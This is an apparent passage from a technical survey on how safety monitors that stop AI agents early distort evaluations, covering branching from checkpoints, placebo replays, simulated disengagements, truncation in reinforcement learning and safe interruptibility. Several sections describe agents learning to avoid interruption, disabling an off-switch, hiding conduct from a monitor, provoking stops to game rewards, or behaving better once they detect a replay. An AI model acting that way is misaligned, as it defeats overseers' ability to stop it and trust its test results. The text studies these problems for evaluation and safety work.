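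The false-cut rate depended on how Pan and colleagues labelled the training data. They first labelled every step of a failed run as failing. Because failed and successful runs often begin the same way, the monitor learned to treat ordinary first steps as signs of failure. At a threshold of 0.5, it cut between 87.3 and 93.0 per cent of successful runs, depending on the features it used. They then had a language model find the *key step* in each failed run, meaning the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from there on as failing. The false-cut rate fell to between 27.6 and 28.6 per cent.

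That rate is still high enough to distort a test. If the tester scored cut runs as failures, an agent that solves half of its tasks would appear to solve about 36 per cent. Raising the threshold reduces false cuts, but the monitor then misses more failures. When Pan and colleagues allowed at most 5 per cent false cuts, the monitor with all its features cut 19.9 per cent of failed runs at or after their key step. That share rose to 41.2 per cent when they allowed up to 20 per cent false cuts. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Pan and colleagues chose each threshold on the same runs they used to evaluate it.

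### Successes lost and costs saved

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) replayed finished runs by coding agents to see whether stopping early saves money. Their monitor consists of five small language models that read the agent's last three actions and results at step 5 and every third step after that. For each agent, the researchers set a threshold that would stop at most 5 per cent of the successful runs in a calibration set, then applied it to other runs on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

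| Benchmark and agent | Tasks solved without stops | Successful runs stopped | Tasks solved with stops | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified: GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.0% | 1.0% | 71.3% | −4.5% |
| Verified: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 76.7% | +0.2% |
| Pro: GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.6% | 27.8% | 48.8% | −24.2% |
| Pro: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2% | 8.4% | 46.0% | −30.6% |

On Pro, the stops cut GPT-5.6 Luna's lead from 17.4 percentage points to 2.8. On Verified, the same threshold had stopped almost none of its successful runs. Liang and colleagues suggest that its successful runs on Pro were longer, so the monitor had more chances to stop them by mistake. Without the complete runs, the two agents would have appeared similar in ability.

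The stops on Pro still saved money. Let *g* be the share of running costs that the stops avoid, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and *r* the share of successes lost. Then

new cost per solved task / old cost per solved task = (1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

so stopping pays if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. For GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, *g* − *m* was about 45 per cent, well above the 27.8 per cent of successes lost. An accurate monitor can still lose money if it is expensive. Claude Opus 5 predicted failures best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, but it avoided 16.0 per cent of running costs while adding 44.9 per cent in monitoring costs. The cost per solved task rose by 34.7 per cent.

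A finished run shows only one continuation of each prefix. Pan et al. and Liang et al. both caution that a failed run might have recovered with a different continuation. To find out how often failed runs would recover, the tester has to continue them from the same point several times.

### Branching from checkpoints

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did this for two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They ran 1,562 ordinary episodes, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 continuations, or *branches*. The method has five steps:

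1. Run an ordinary episode and save the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Check that restoring a saved state, or *checkpoint*, reproduces the rest of the original episode when nothing random interferes.
3. Restore each checkpoint and run four branches with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. Each branch has only the steps left from the original 220.
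4. Estimate the chance of success, and run up to 16 branches where the answer is close.
5. Find the last checkpoint from which success was still likely.

The researchers repeated steps 3 to 5 with a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, releases any held object and pulls back before the model resumes control. They used a cautious estimate of the chance of success to avoid declaring a checkpoint recoverable because of a few lucky branches. The estimate had to reach 50 per cent, which requires three successes in four branches or ten in 16.

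In the replay check, all 3,000 restored checkpoints reproduced the recorded joint positions exactly. A stricter test then showed that, in tasks with artificial sensor noise, some restored episodes gave the model different observations from the originals. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues fixed the software and reran those branches. A tester who restores a language model agent should likewise compare everything the agent reads, not only the files and databases.

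One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 episodes on LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered manipulation tasks. In 14 of these, at least one checkpoint was recoverable by continuing alone. Counting the scripted recovery as well raised the number to 34. The other 32 had no checkpoint that was recoverable by either method.

The number 14 depends on the random disturbances. Without them, continuing never succeeded in the 61 failures that the researchers could replay exactly, as one would expect from repeating a failed run. The scripted recovery still worked in 31 of them. But for a version of OpenVLA-OFT weakened by stronger noise, only 41 of 87 failures were recoverable with the script, compared with 51 when the arm continued without it.

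The result also depends on how much budget the continued episode gets. For the second model, π0.5, replacing the leftover steps with a fresh budget changed whether 29 of 55 failures counted as recoverable. A tester who continues a stopped agent should therefore give it the steps, tokens and time it had left.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping a robot and starting again is worthwhile. They measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful episode costs a tenth of a reset in running time. Let *p* be the share of episodes that fail without a monitor. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays is

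*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

OpenVLA-OFT failed 13.7 per cent of episodes on LIBERO-Plus. One simple monitor, which counted how long the arm had barely moved, gave an alarm in 87.9 per cent of those failures, at step 133 on average. Stopping there saves 87 steps, so the average saving over all failures is about 0.08 resets. A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and try again. The break-even rate is

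0.159 × 0.079/1.24 = 1.0 per cent

The researchers had tuned the monitor for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the rate on new episodes was 7.25 per cent. Each completed task therefore needed about 0.08 more resets than it would have without a monitor.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent across the two models. Stopping early saves little, because a failed episode that uses all 220 steps wastes running time equal to only 0.23 resets. The limit would be higher if failures broke expensive equipment, and many more false alarms could be justified when monitoring an AI agent that might leak a database.

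The study also shows that a tester can easily overrate a silent monitor. Every failed episode lasted the full 220 steps, so episode length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored the simple monitor only on an early part of each episode, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

### A placebo for restarted agents

An agent may succeed on a second try even if nobody corrects its mistake, so *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares each correction with a placebo. Its agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. To restore a failed run, the software repeats the recorded actions from the start and checks that every response matches the original byte for byte. A second model, the diagnoser, chooses one step and a replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. For the placebo, the software repeats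 the agent's own action at that step, and the agent again continues five times. The diagnoser's score is the difference between the two success rates.

Canale and Soulis selected 62 runs that had failed consistently, yet repeating the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7 per cent of the time. The best diagnoser, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over its placebo. In one run, most diagnosers rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times. When the agent repeated its own refund at that step, it succeeded three times out of five.

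To learn what a stopped agent would have done, the tester needs only the placebo branch, in which the software restores the episode to just before the stop, keeps the agent's own action and lets the agent continue. One continuation is weak evidence about a particular episode, as Canale and Soulis found when they selected their runs. They replayed 65 successful runs from the first irreversible action, and 24 of them succeeded fewer than four times out of five. Of 78 runs that had seemed to fail consistently, 16 succeeded at least twice.

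Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs live, where they saw only the run so far and could replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could read the whole failed run, but by 30.6 points on the same runs when it supervised live. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference. A reviewer's success with finished transcripts is therefore weak evidence that it would make a good live monitor.

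### Waymo's simulated disengagements

A tester can't restore a public road to an earlier moment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to predict what Waymo's self-driving cars would have done if a safety driver had not taken over. The paper's term for such a takeover is *disengagement*. The data cover 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area with a trained driver at the wheel and 65,000 miles without one.

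The simulation starts from the car's position and speed at the disengagement. The software version running at the time then drives the simulated car, using the recorded sensor data. At first, the other road users follow their recorded paths. If the simulated car overlaps with one of them, a model of human reactions replaces that road user's recorded path.

Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The car behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so if the simulation replayed its recorded motion, it would hit the slower simulated car. A real driver would probably have braked, and the reaction model accounts for that.

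Schwall and colleagues report 47 contacts with other vehicles or people, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Of these, 18 happened as reported and 29 are predictions from simulation. Two of the 29 were real contacts after a disengagement, but the researchers counted the simulated outcome without the safety driver because it was worse. Without the simulations, the count would have been 20, fewer than half of the total. Five of the eight most serious events, those in which an airbag opened or would have opened, were also simulated.

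The simulation predicted no contact in more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements, so the 27 predicted contacts came from more than 27,000 disengagements. If it wrongly ruled out contact in just one disengagement in a thousand, it missed about as many contacts as it found. Such misses are possible because the simulation first checks whether the recorded paths overlap and runs the reaction model only if they do. The reaction model can therefore remove a contact found in the first stage but cannot add one that the first stage missed.

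Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations may have predicted some contacts that other drivers might have avoided, and missed crashes that a distracted driver might have caused. Their reaction model gives a single response to each situation, although people differ. They suggest assigning probabilities to a range of responses instead. Some results also depend on a judgement about how one driver would have behaved. For example, in a predicted head-on crash, they assumed that a driver on the wrong side of the road was impaired or very tired and would not have swerved.

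Waymo has never relied on these simulations alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to decide whether a car is ready, and describes closed-track tests that check the simulation's assumptions. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo expects to rely on simulation and supervised driving before deployment and more on observed results afterwards. It cites the first million miles with passengers and no safety driver, in which all 20 contacts were real rather than simulated.

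That is about 20 contacts per million miles, compared with about 8 in the earlier data, which includes predicted contacts. The two datasets cover different years and kinds of driving, so the difference doesn't show that the simulation missed contacts. Favaro and colleagues also warn that comparisons with human drivers are difficult, because Waymo detects minor contacts that people often don't report, and serious crashes are too rare in its data to give a reliable rate.

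### Simulated people and services

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) copies a simulated two-car scene, makes the front car brake in the copy and records whether the car behind hits it. With its default settings, a standard driver model was too cautious to cause any collisions because it keeps a very large gap, so the study varied the simulated drivers from timid to aggressive.

Simulators that learn from recorded driving can inherit the bias they are supposed to correct. Their training data contain few crashes, partly because drivers and safety operators usually prevent them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that two such simulators, given footage from just before real collisions, often generated a future without a collision. The paper also reports that training a simulator on a roughly equal mix of accident videos and routine driving made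 its collision predictions more faithful.

The same could happen with agents. If a monitor has halted every attempt to copy a customer database, the logs contain no examples of what follows such an attempt, and the predictions of a simulator trained on them would be based on milder episodes that the monitor allowed to continue.

A realistic image of a simulated car doesn't show that its driver would react as a person would. Waymo (2026) describes a newer simulator, the Waymo World Model, that can start from a real drive and generate camera and laser data for a different route. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings fail when the new route differs too much from the recorded one. Waymo reports that its model stays realistic in those cases, although long simulations remain harder to keep stable.

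Language model agents also deal with people and outside services. If an agent emails a supplier to ask for a password, what happens next depends on the reply. The agent would look safe if the simulated supplier always refused and dangerous if the supplier always complied, so the tester can run both versions and report the range of results.

### States that cannot be restored

Continuing a language model agent requires its full message history and the files, databases and running programs it was using. A tester can save all of this on a sealed-off machine, but not on a live website. Pan and colleagues could run a silent monitor on both of their benchmarks, but branching would be practical only on WebArena-Lite. Replaying an agent's recorded actions on live services would also repeat their effects, such as sending every email again.

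Canale and Soulis warn that companies update the models they offer online, so a branch run months later may test a different agent. About two thirds of their failed runs came from models with downloadable weights, which a tester can keep fixed.

When the tester can't rerun an episode, the report should make that clear. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, separately reports alternative continuations that were "executed" (rerun from a saved state), "validated" (a fixed rule settles the outcome) and "estimated" (the outcome was only inferred). An outcome could be validated, for example, if a file's permissions prevent sharing. Checking them settles whether an attempt to share the file would have succeeded, but not what the agent would have tried next.

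### How many continuations to sample

The number of branches a tester needs depends on whether they want to know about one episode or the whole agent. If three of five branches end in harm, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that episode's chance of harm runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses between seven and 100 simulations to decide whether a careful driver would crash more than half the time. Seven are enough only if they all have the same outcome, because if the true chance of a crash were 50 per cent, seven crashes in a row would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

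Extra branches help less in estimating an agent's overall harm rate. If the tester continues each of A's 180 stopped episodes once, the 95 per cent margin of error on the harm rate A would have had without stops is 2.2 percentage points. Five branches per stopped episode reduce it to 1.8 points at best, and unlimited branches to 1.7. Doubling the number of episodes, and still continuing each stopped episode once, reduces it to 1.5. Branches from the same episode share everything that happened before the stop, so adding more of them mostly gives more information about that episode.

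Counting every branch as a separate episode would therefore make the result look too certain. Tasks can also be related, as in LIBERO-Plus, where the episodes were variations on ten basic tasks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues accounted for this, the confidence interval for the simple monitor's additional resets per task widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

Adding branches only at uncertain checkpoints gave nearly the same classifications as running 32 branches at every checkpoint. In a retest of 20 failed episodes, the classification differed at only 15 of 1,120 checkpoints, and no episode changed between recoverable and unrecoverable.

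### Agents that notice the replay

A restored agent may find clues that something is wrong, such as a clock that has jumped forward or a website that has stopped updating. If it concludes that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would have in the original episode. Checking that every earlier response matches the original removes clues from the prefix, but new ones can appear after the restart.

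The placebo doesn't solve this problem for harm rates. In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis subtract one branch's success rate from the other's, which cancels any effect of restarting that is equal in both. A tester estimating what the harm rate would be without stops has no second rate to subtract, so the effect of restarting remains in the estimate.

Suppose the monitor stopped every warned episode and the tester restored them all. If the agents behaved normally, the tester would find the true rates of 14.0 per cent for A and 10.1 per cent for B. But if only A noticed the replay, and it did harm in 25 per cent of its restored episodes instead of 50, its estimated rate would be 9.0 per cent and it would look safer than B.

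The tester can check the replay method on episodes that the monitor allowed to continue after a warning, by restoring them at the moment of the warning and comparing the replays with what really happened. In the original example, 10 of A's 20 such episodes ended in harm. If only 3 of 20 replays ended in harm, the tester should suspect that the restart had changed A's behaviour. With so few episodes, the check would miss a small change.

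### Continuing a dangerous episode in a sandbox

When continuing an episode could do real damage, the operator can stop the live episode and continue a copy in a sandbox. This works even for warnings so serious that the monitor must always stop the live episode. The copy needs fake customers, passwords that don't work on real systems, and an outbox that stores emails without sending them.

These precautions can make the replay less realistic. The agent may notice that something has changed if the tester replaces real customer names in the prefix, and an email held in the outbox gets no reply unless the tester simulates one.

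The sandbox can also fail, as OpenAI's network restrictions did in September, so someone has to be able to halt the copy as well. The tester should report the number of these halts and use worst-case bounds for the continuations they cut off.

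## Safety layers and cut episodes in reinforcement learning

In the comparisons so far, a stop changed only an agent's record. In reinforcement learning, the software updates the agent's policy from its episodes, so a stop can also change what the agent does later. If the software handles stops wrongly during training, the developer has to retrain the agent, whereas a tester who has scored the stops in a log wrongly can analyse the log again.

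### Two targets for the value of a state

Many learning algorithms estimate the *value* of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less:

*v*(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Everything after the first reward is the value of the next state *s*′, multiplied by γ. The value therefore also equals E[*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate *v̂*(*s*) towards a target *y*, which depends on how the step ended:

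*y* = *r*, if the task has truly ended

*y* = *r* + γ*v̂*(*s*′), if the episode continues or something outside the task cuts it off

When an episode truly ends, no further reward is possible, so the value of what follows is zero. If an outside cut ends the episode, more reward would have followed, and the algorithm uses its own estimate of that reward. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. Software can distinguish the two cases using Gymnasium's separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags.

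Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, indefinitely, and γ is 0.99. The true value of every state is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If the software cuts the episode 50 steps ahead and treats the cut as final, the value appears to be

(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 39.5

The missing 60.5 is the value of the state at the cut, 100, discounted over 50 steps. The error depends on how far away the cut is:

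| Steps until the cut | Apparent value if the cut counts as final |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 |
| 200 | 86.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 |

Often the agent can't tell how far away the cut is. If all states look the same to it and every episode lasts 50 steps, one update in 50 has a target of 1 and the others have a target of 1 + 0.99*v̂*. The estimate then settles at about 33.6. This error can change the agent's choices. If it could earn 50 points by finishing the task immediately, it should refuse, because continuing is worth 100, but it would accept because it values continuing at only 33.6.

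### Time limits

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. Some limits are part of the task, like the final whistle in a football match. These limits truly end the episode, but the agent needs to know how much time is left, because the same position is worth more early in the match than late. Other limits exist only to restart the agent often and give it more varied experience. For these, the software should add the discounted value of the next state at the cut, a method the paper calls *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

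In a small grid world, reaching one corner earns 50 points and reaching the opposite corner earns 20. The agent loses one point per move and none for staying still, and the software ends every episode after three steps. A standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that was given the remaining time stayed still when both goals were out of reach. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy without a time limit.

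Pardo and colleagues also trained simulated robots, using ten random seeds for each task. A hopping robot trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. The method clearly outperformed the standard method on a walking robot and on a task in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. The cube task used training episodes of 50 steps and test episodes of 1,000.

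When the hopping robot could instead see how many of its 300 steps remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This made it better at covering ground in 300 steps but worse at hopping indefinitely, because it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Mistaken targets also interfere with *experience replay*, in which an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them repeatedly. As the agent's behaviour changes, it reaches the time limit in different states, so the stored cuts no longer match its behaviour. In one grid world, learning got much worse as the store grew, but with partial-episode bootstrapping its size made almost no difference.

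Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found similar gains in *Learning to Locomote*, using a different learning algorithm and physics simulator. The gains were largest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, that often reached the time limit. A robot that usually falls over before the limit has few episodes cut short by it, so there is little to correct.

Pardo and colleagues say that bootstrapping is valid for any cut from outside the task, which would include a monitor's halt. But it needs a reliable estimate of the next state's value, and they suggest varying the starting states so that the agent explores enough to provide one. With a fixed time limit, one episode may be cut at a state that another episode reaches early, so the algorithm can learn what follows that state. But if a monitor halts every episode that shows a certain warning sign, there are no data on what follows the sign,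 so positivity fails and the estimate is a guess based on other states.

### Violations that end the episode

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a safety layer for physical systems such as robots and data centre cooling. It changes the agent's proposed action *a* as little as possible to keep a measured quantity, such as a temperature, below a limit *C*. If the current measurement is *c*, the layer predicts that the next one will be *c* + *g* · *a*, where a small neural network calculates the sensitivity *g* from the current state. When only one limit is at risk, the corrected action is

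*a*\* = *a* − λ*g*, where λ = max(0, (*c* + *g* · *a* − *C*)/(*g* · *g*))

Suppose the measurement is 0.85, the limit is 0.90, *g* is 0.1 and the agent proposes an action of 1. The prediction is 0.95, which is 0.05 over the limit, so λ is 0.05/0.01, or 5. The layer reduces the action to 0.5, which lowers the prediction to 0.90.

The researchers trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They tested the layer on two tasks in which a ball follows a moving target and two in which a spaceship has to reach a target without touching a wall. Leaving the permitted area ended the episode. With the layer, the agent never violated a limit in ten training runs per task. They also trained agents without the layer but with a penalty for approaching the boundary. A significant share of episodes ended in a violation at each of the six penalty-zone widths they tested.

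In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned a good policy. The others kept hitting walls, which ended their episodes before they could reach the target, the only source of reward. Higher rewards with the layer therefore partly reflect longer episodes, not only better decisions at each step.

The violation counts can understate differences between agents, because an episode that ends at its first violation can contribute only one. Suppose one agent has a 1 per cent chance of a violation at every step, another has a 10 per cent chance, and each episode has at most 100 steps. If episodes continued after a violation, the agents would average 1 and 10 violations per episode. When the first violation ends the episode, they average 0.63 and almost exactly 1. The second agent's count is then only 1.6 times as high, although it is ten times as likely to commit a violation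 at each step.

Dividing violations by steps run restores the factor of ten here because the hazards are constant. The cap doesn't affect the main result of Dalal and colleagues, because zero violations also means a rate of zero. But it does affect comparisons among the agents without the layer, whose risks may differ more than their violation counts do.

The results for trained agents come from the agent and the safety layer acting together. In a video from Dalal and colleagues, the layer intervenes less often as training proceeds, which they interpret as the agent learning to avoid the walls itself. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the trained agent would crash with the layer switched off.

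### Interventions during training but not deployment

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, aimed to train agents that would be safe without a safety layer. Their method, SAILR, compares the estimated risk of a violation after the agent's proposed action with the risk if a backup policy acted instead. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a set threshold, the backup takes over.

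For example, if the risk is 30 per cent after the agent's action and 5 per cent after the backup's, the difference is 25 percentage points and the backup probably takes over. If both risks are 90 per cent, the agent continues, because the backup wouldn't help.

For the learning algorithm, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. The backup policy continues to control the robot, but the agent doesn't learn from those steps. The method deliberately treats an outside cut as a true end because it aims to teach the agent never to need the backup, rather than to estimate what the agent would have earned without the cut.

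The cost is that the agent can't learn from the situations in which the backup takes over, even if the best policy passes through them. Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss:

loss in value ≤ 2*P*/(1 − γ) + ε

Here *P* is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, and ε measures how far the algorithm is from solving its training problem perfectly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ at 0.99 the highest possible value is 100. Interventions lower the value by at most 2 points if *P* is 1 per cent, and by at most 40 if it is 20 per cent.

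A similar proof bounds the risk of violations after deployment, but it assumes that whenever some action would trigger an intervention, at least one other available action wouldn't. Otherwise the agent may reach a state where it can't avoid the penalty, and the rewards it collects on the way may outweigh that penalty.

Experiments with the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, show why this condition matters. The robot earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One version of SAILR used a simple rule that predicted the height after the proposed action. The robot committed no violations during training, but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the layer. They think this probably happened because the rule sometimes left the robot no acceptable action. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced robots that were consistently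 safe without the layer.

A tester who looked only at the training record would have given the simple rule a perfect score. To compare agents that will be deployed without a safety layer, the tester has to run them without one, at least in simulation.

### Rewards that favour short or long episodes

Two agents that behave equally well at every step get different total rewards if a monitor stops one earlier. Suppose it stops one agent after 50 steps and lets the other run for 100. If an agent earns 1 point per step, the totals are 50 and 100. If it loses 1 point per step, as in tasks it should finish quickly, the totals are −50 and −100, and the agent stopped early looks better.

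Software that treats stops as final can also distort what an agent learns. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100, but an episode stopped after 50 steps appears to be worth −39.5. The agent can therefore improve its score by provoking stops. If rewards are positive, it can improve its score by avoiding stops, either by behaving better or by hiding its conduct from the monitor.

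Reda and colleagues measured how such incentives affect a simulated walker that receives a bonus for every time step it stays upright. With a bonus of 1, it learned to walk. With no bonus, it had trouble discovering how to walk. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance in place, because standing still was a safe way to keep collecting the bonus. The researchers tested all three versions without the bonus, so the scores measured walking, not the survival bonus. Testers can likewise exclude termination penalties and survival bonuses from the scores they use to compare agents.

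SAILR's penalty creates a different incentive. A real violation only ends further reward, while an intervention ends it and also subtracts a point. Wagener and colleagues chose this penalty to discourage anything that triggers the backup. But if the safety layer missed some violations, an agent would lose less reward from a missed violation than from an intervention.

When a tester plans the cuts in advance, correcting the total is simple. Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning*, divide the total reward at each step by the number of episodes that reached it. Suppose eight episodes last 10 steps, two last 50, and every step earns 1 point. The average total is 18 points, although a full episode earns 50. Dividing step by step gives 1 point for each of the 50 steps, and these add up to the correct total of 50.

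This estimate is unbiased as long as at least one episode runs to full length. Poiani and colleagues recommend cutting some episodes short because discounting gives early rewards more weight, so a fixed budget is better used to collect them. Their method doesn't correct for informative stops.

### Agents that learn to avoid interruption

An agent can learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Ignoring the time each job takes, the outdoor job is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to prefer working inside, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

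"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. In this framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions with those of another policy, such as one that stands still, and the episode continues. Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm.

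Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. They use different targets:

Q-learning: *y* = *r* + γ × (highest *Q* of any action in *s*′)

Sarsa: *y* = *r* + γ × (*Q* of the action actually taken in *s*′)

When an operator overrides the agent, the operator chooses the action taken. Sarsa learns from that action as if the agent had chosen it, so the values it learns include the effect of interruptions. Q-learning's updates use the best available action, regardless of who was in control, so it learns the values without interruptions.

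Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor γ of 0.5. One action always earns 0.9 and never leads to an interruption, so repeating it forever is worth 1.8. A second action earns 1 but leads to a state where the operator may force the agent to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the second action is worth 2.0, and Q-learning learns to prefer it. If the operator intervenes at least half of the time, the second action is worth less than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to avoid the state.

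A small change repairs Sarsa. The target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the operator's action. This is similar to off-policy evaluation. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data would probably introduce a bias of its own.

The proofs require some chance that the agent continues uninterrupted, though this chance can shrink towards zero over time. If the operator always interrupted in certain situations, the agent might never explore enough to find the best policy. The results also apply to interruptions that override the agent's actions while the episode continues. If a stop ends the episode and the software treats it as a true end, Q-learning uses the reward alone as its target, and the agent learns that stops reduce its return.

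*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of this problem. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the direct path, it has a 50 per cent chance of being held in place until the episode ends at step 100. It can take a longer path to press a button that disables the interruption.

Suppose the direct path takes 6 steps and the longer one takes 10. An agent that leaves the button alone earns 44 points in half of its episodes and −100 in the rest, an average of −28. An agent that presses the button earns 40 every time, so ordinary training favours pressing. The test counts only episodes without an interruption, so the agent that leaves the button alone scores 44 and the one that presses it scores 40.

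Dropping the interrupted episodes is acceptable here because a coin flip determines which episodes are interrupted. If a monitor interrupted them in response to the agent's behaviour, the same score would have the selection bias described earlier. Leike and colleagues call their measure imperfect and warn that training on it could introduce a bias. For instance, an agent trained on it might benefit from being interrupted whenever an episode was going badly.

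*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulated world, where it continues to collect reward as if it had not been interrupted. Because the agent loses no reward, it has no reason to learn to avoid interruption. This resembles continuing a stopped episode in a sandbox, but the purpose is to protect the agent's training. The method would fail if the agent could tell the simulation from the real world.

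Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, are common in training language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues state that these methods aren't safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes helps. A developer who trains a language model agent behind a monitor therefore can't assume that the agent will be indifferent to being stopped.

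### Cutting language model training runs early

*ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) modifies PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, to save computing power when training language models on mathematics problems. In ordinary PPO, a model that makes a mistake early in its reasoning still keeps writing until it finishes its answer or reaches a cap, which is 8,192 tokens in this paper. ESPO tries to detect failing attempts and stop them early.

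At each token, ESPO calculates how much less likely the chosen token was than the model's favourite:

regret = log(probability of the most likely token) − log(probability of the chosen token)

ESPO keeps a running average of this regret, rescaled to its usual level, and ends the attempt when the average is high compared with the estimated value of continuing. A promising attempt can therefore contain more unusual choices before it is cut. ESPO adjusts the threshold to keep the share of cut attempts near 25 per cent, and makes no cuts until the value estimates have had time to settle.

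ESPO gives a cut attempt a reward of −1 and adds no value for what might have followed. Li and colleagues cite Pardo's distinction between outside cuts and true ends, but ESPO treats its own cuts as true ends. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one in ten cut attempts would have succeeded, bootstrapping with accurate estimates would instead give the average cut attempt a value of about 0.1.

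This unfavourable treatment nevertheless produced a better model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Tokens used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 45.25 | 82.94 | 85.43 | 1,072 million |
| ESPO | 46.28 | 85.83 | 87.42 | 839 million |

ESPO used 22 per cent fewer tokens. Its AIME score fell to 43.7 when the researchers removed the penalty, and to 42.4, below ordinary PPO's score, when they cut short the same share of attempts at random. Random stops don't bias a harm rate if a tester drops the stopped episodes, but they can damage training if the algorithm treats each one as a failure, because it then penalizes good reasoning as often as bad.

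To measure how often ESPO was wrong, Li and colleagues let attempts run to the end and recorded where it would have cut them. The false-positive rate averaged 2.7 per cent when training a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper describes this rate in one place as a share of all attempts and in another as a share of the correct ones, but neither is the share of cut attempts that would have succeeded. If the rate is a share of all attempts, and ESPO cut 25 per cent of them as intended, about one in nine of the cut attempts would have reached the right answer.

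Li and colleagues acknowledge that these false positives bias what the model learns, but argue that the better results outweigh this bias. That is a reasonable way to judge a training method, since its purpose is to produce a good model, not to estimate each attempt's value accurately. Average rewards during training are still a poor way to compare ESPO with PPO, because only ESPO's include a −1 for every cut attempt. Test scores are a fairer comparison because ESPO cuts attempts only during training.

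A model trained this way might learn to sound certain instead of reasoning correctly, because the regret is small whenever it picks the token it rates most probable. Li and colleagues tracked how evenly the smaller model spread its probability over possible tokens and found that it stayed less certain under ESPO than under PPO, which is evidence against this concern. But they also report that ESPO is slow to detect a model that is confidently wrong. ESPO therefore cuts mainly hesitant attempts and lets some confident mistakes run to the end.

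## Stopping rules in red-teaming and adaptive testing

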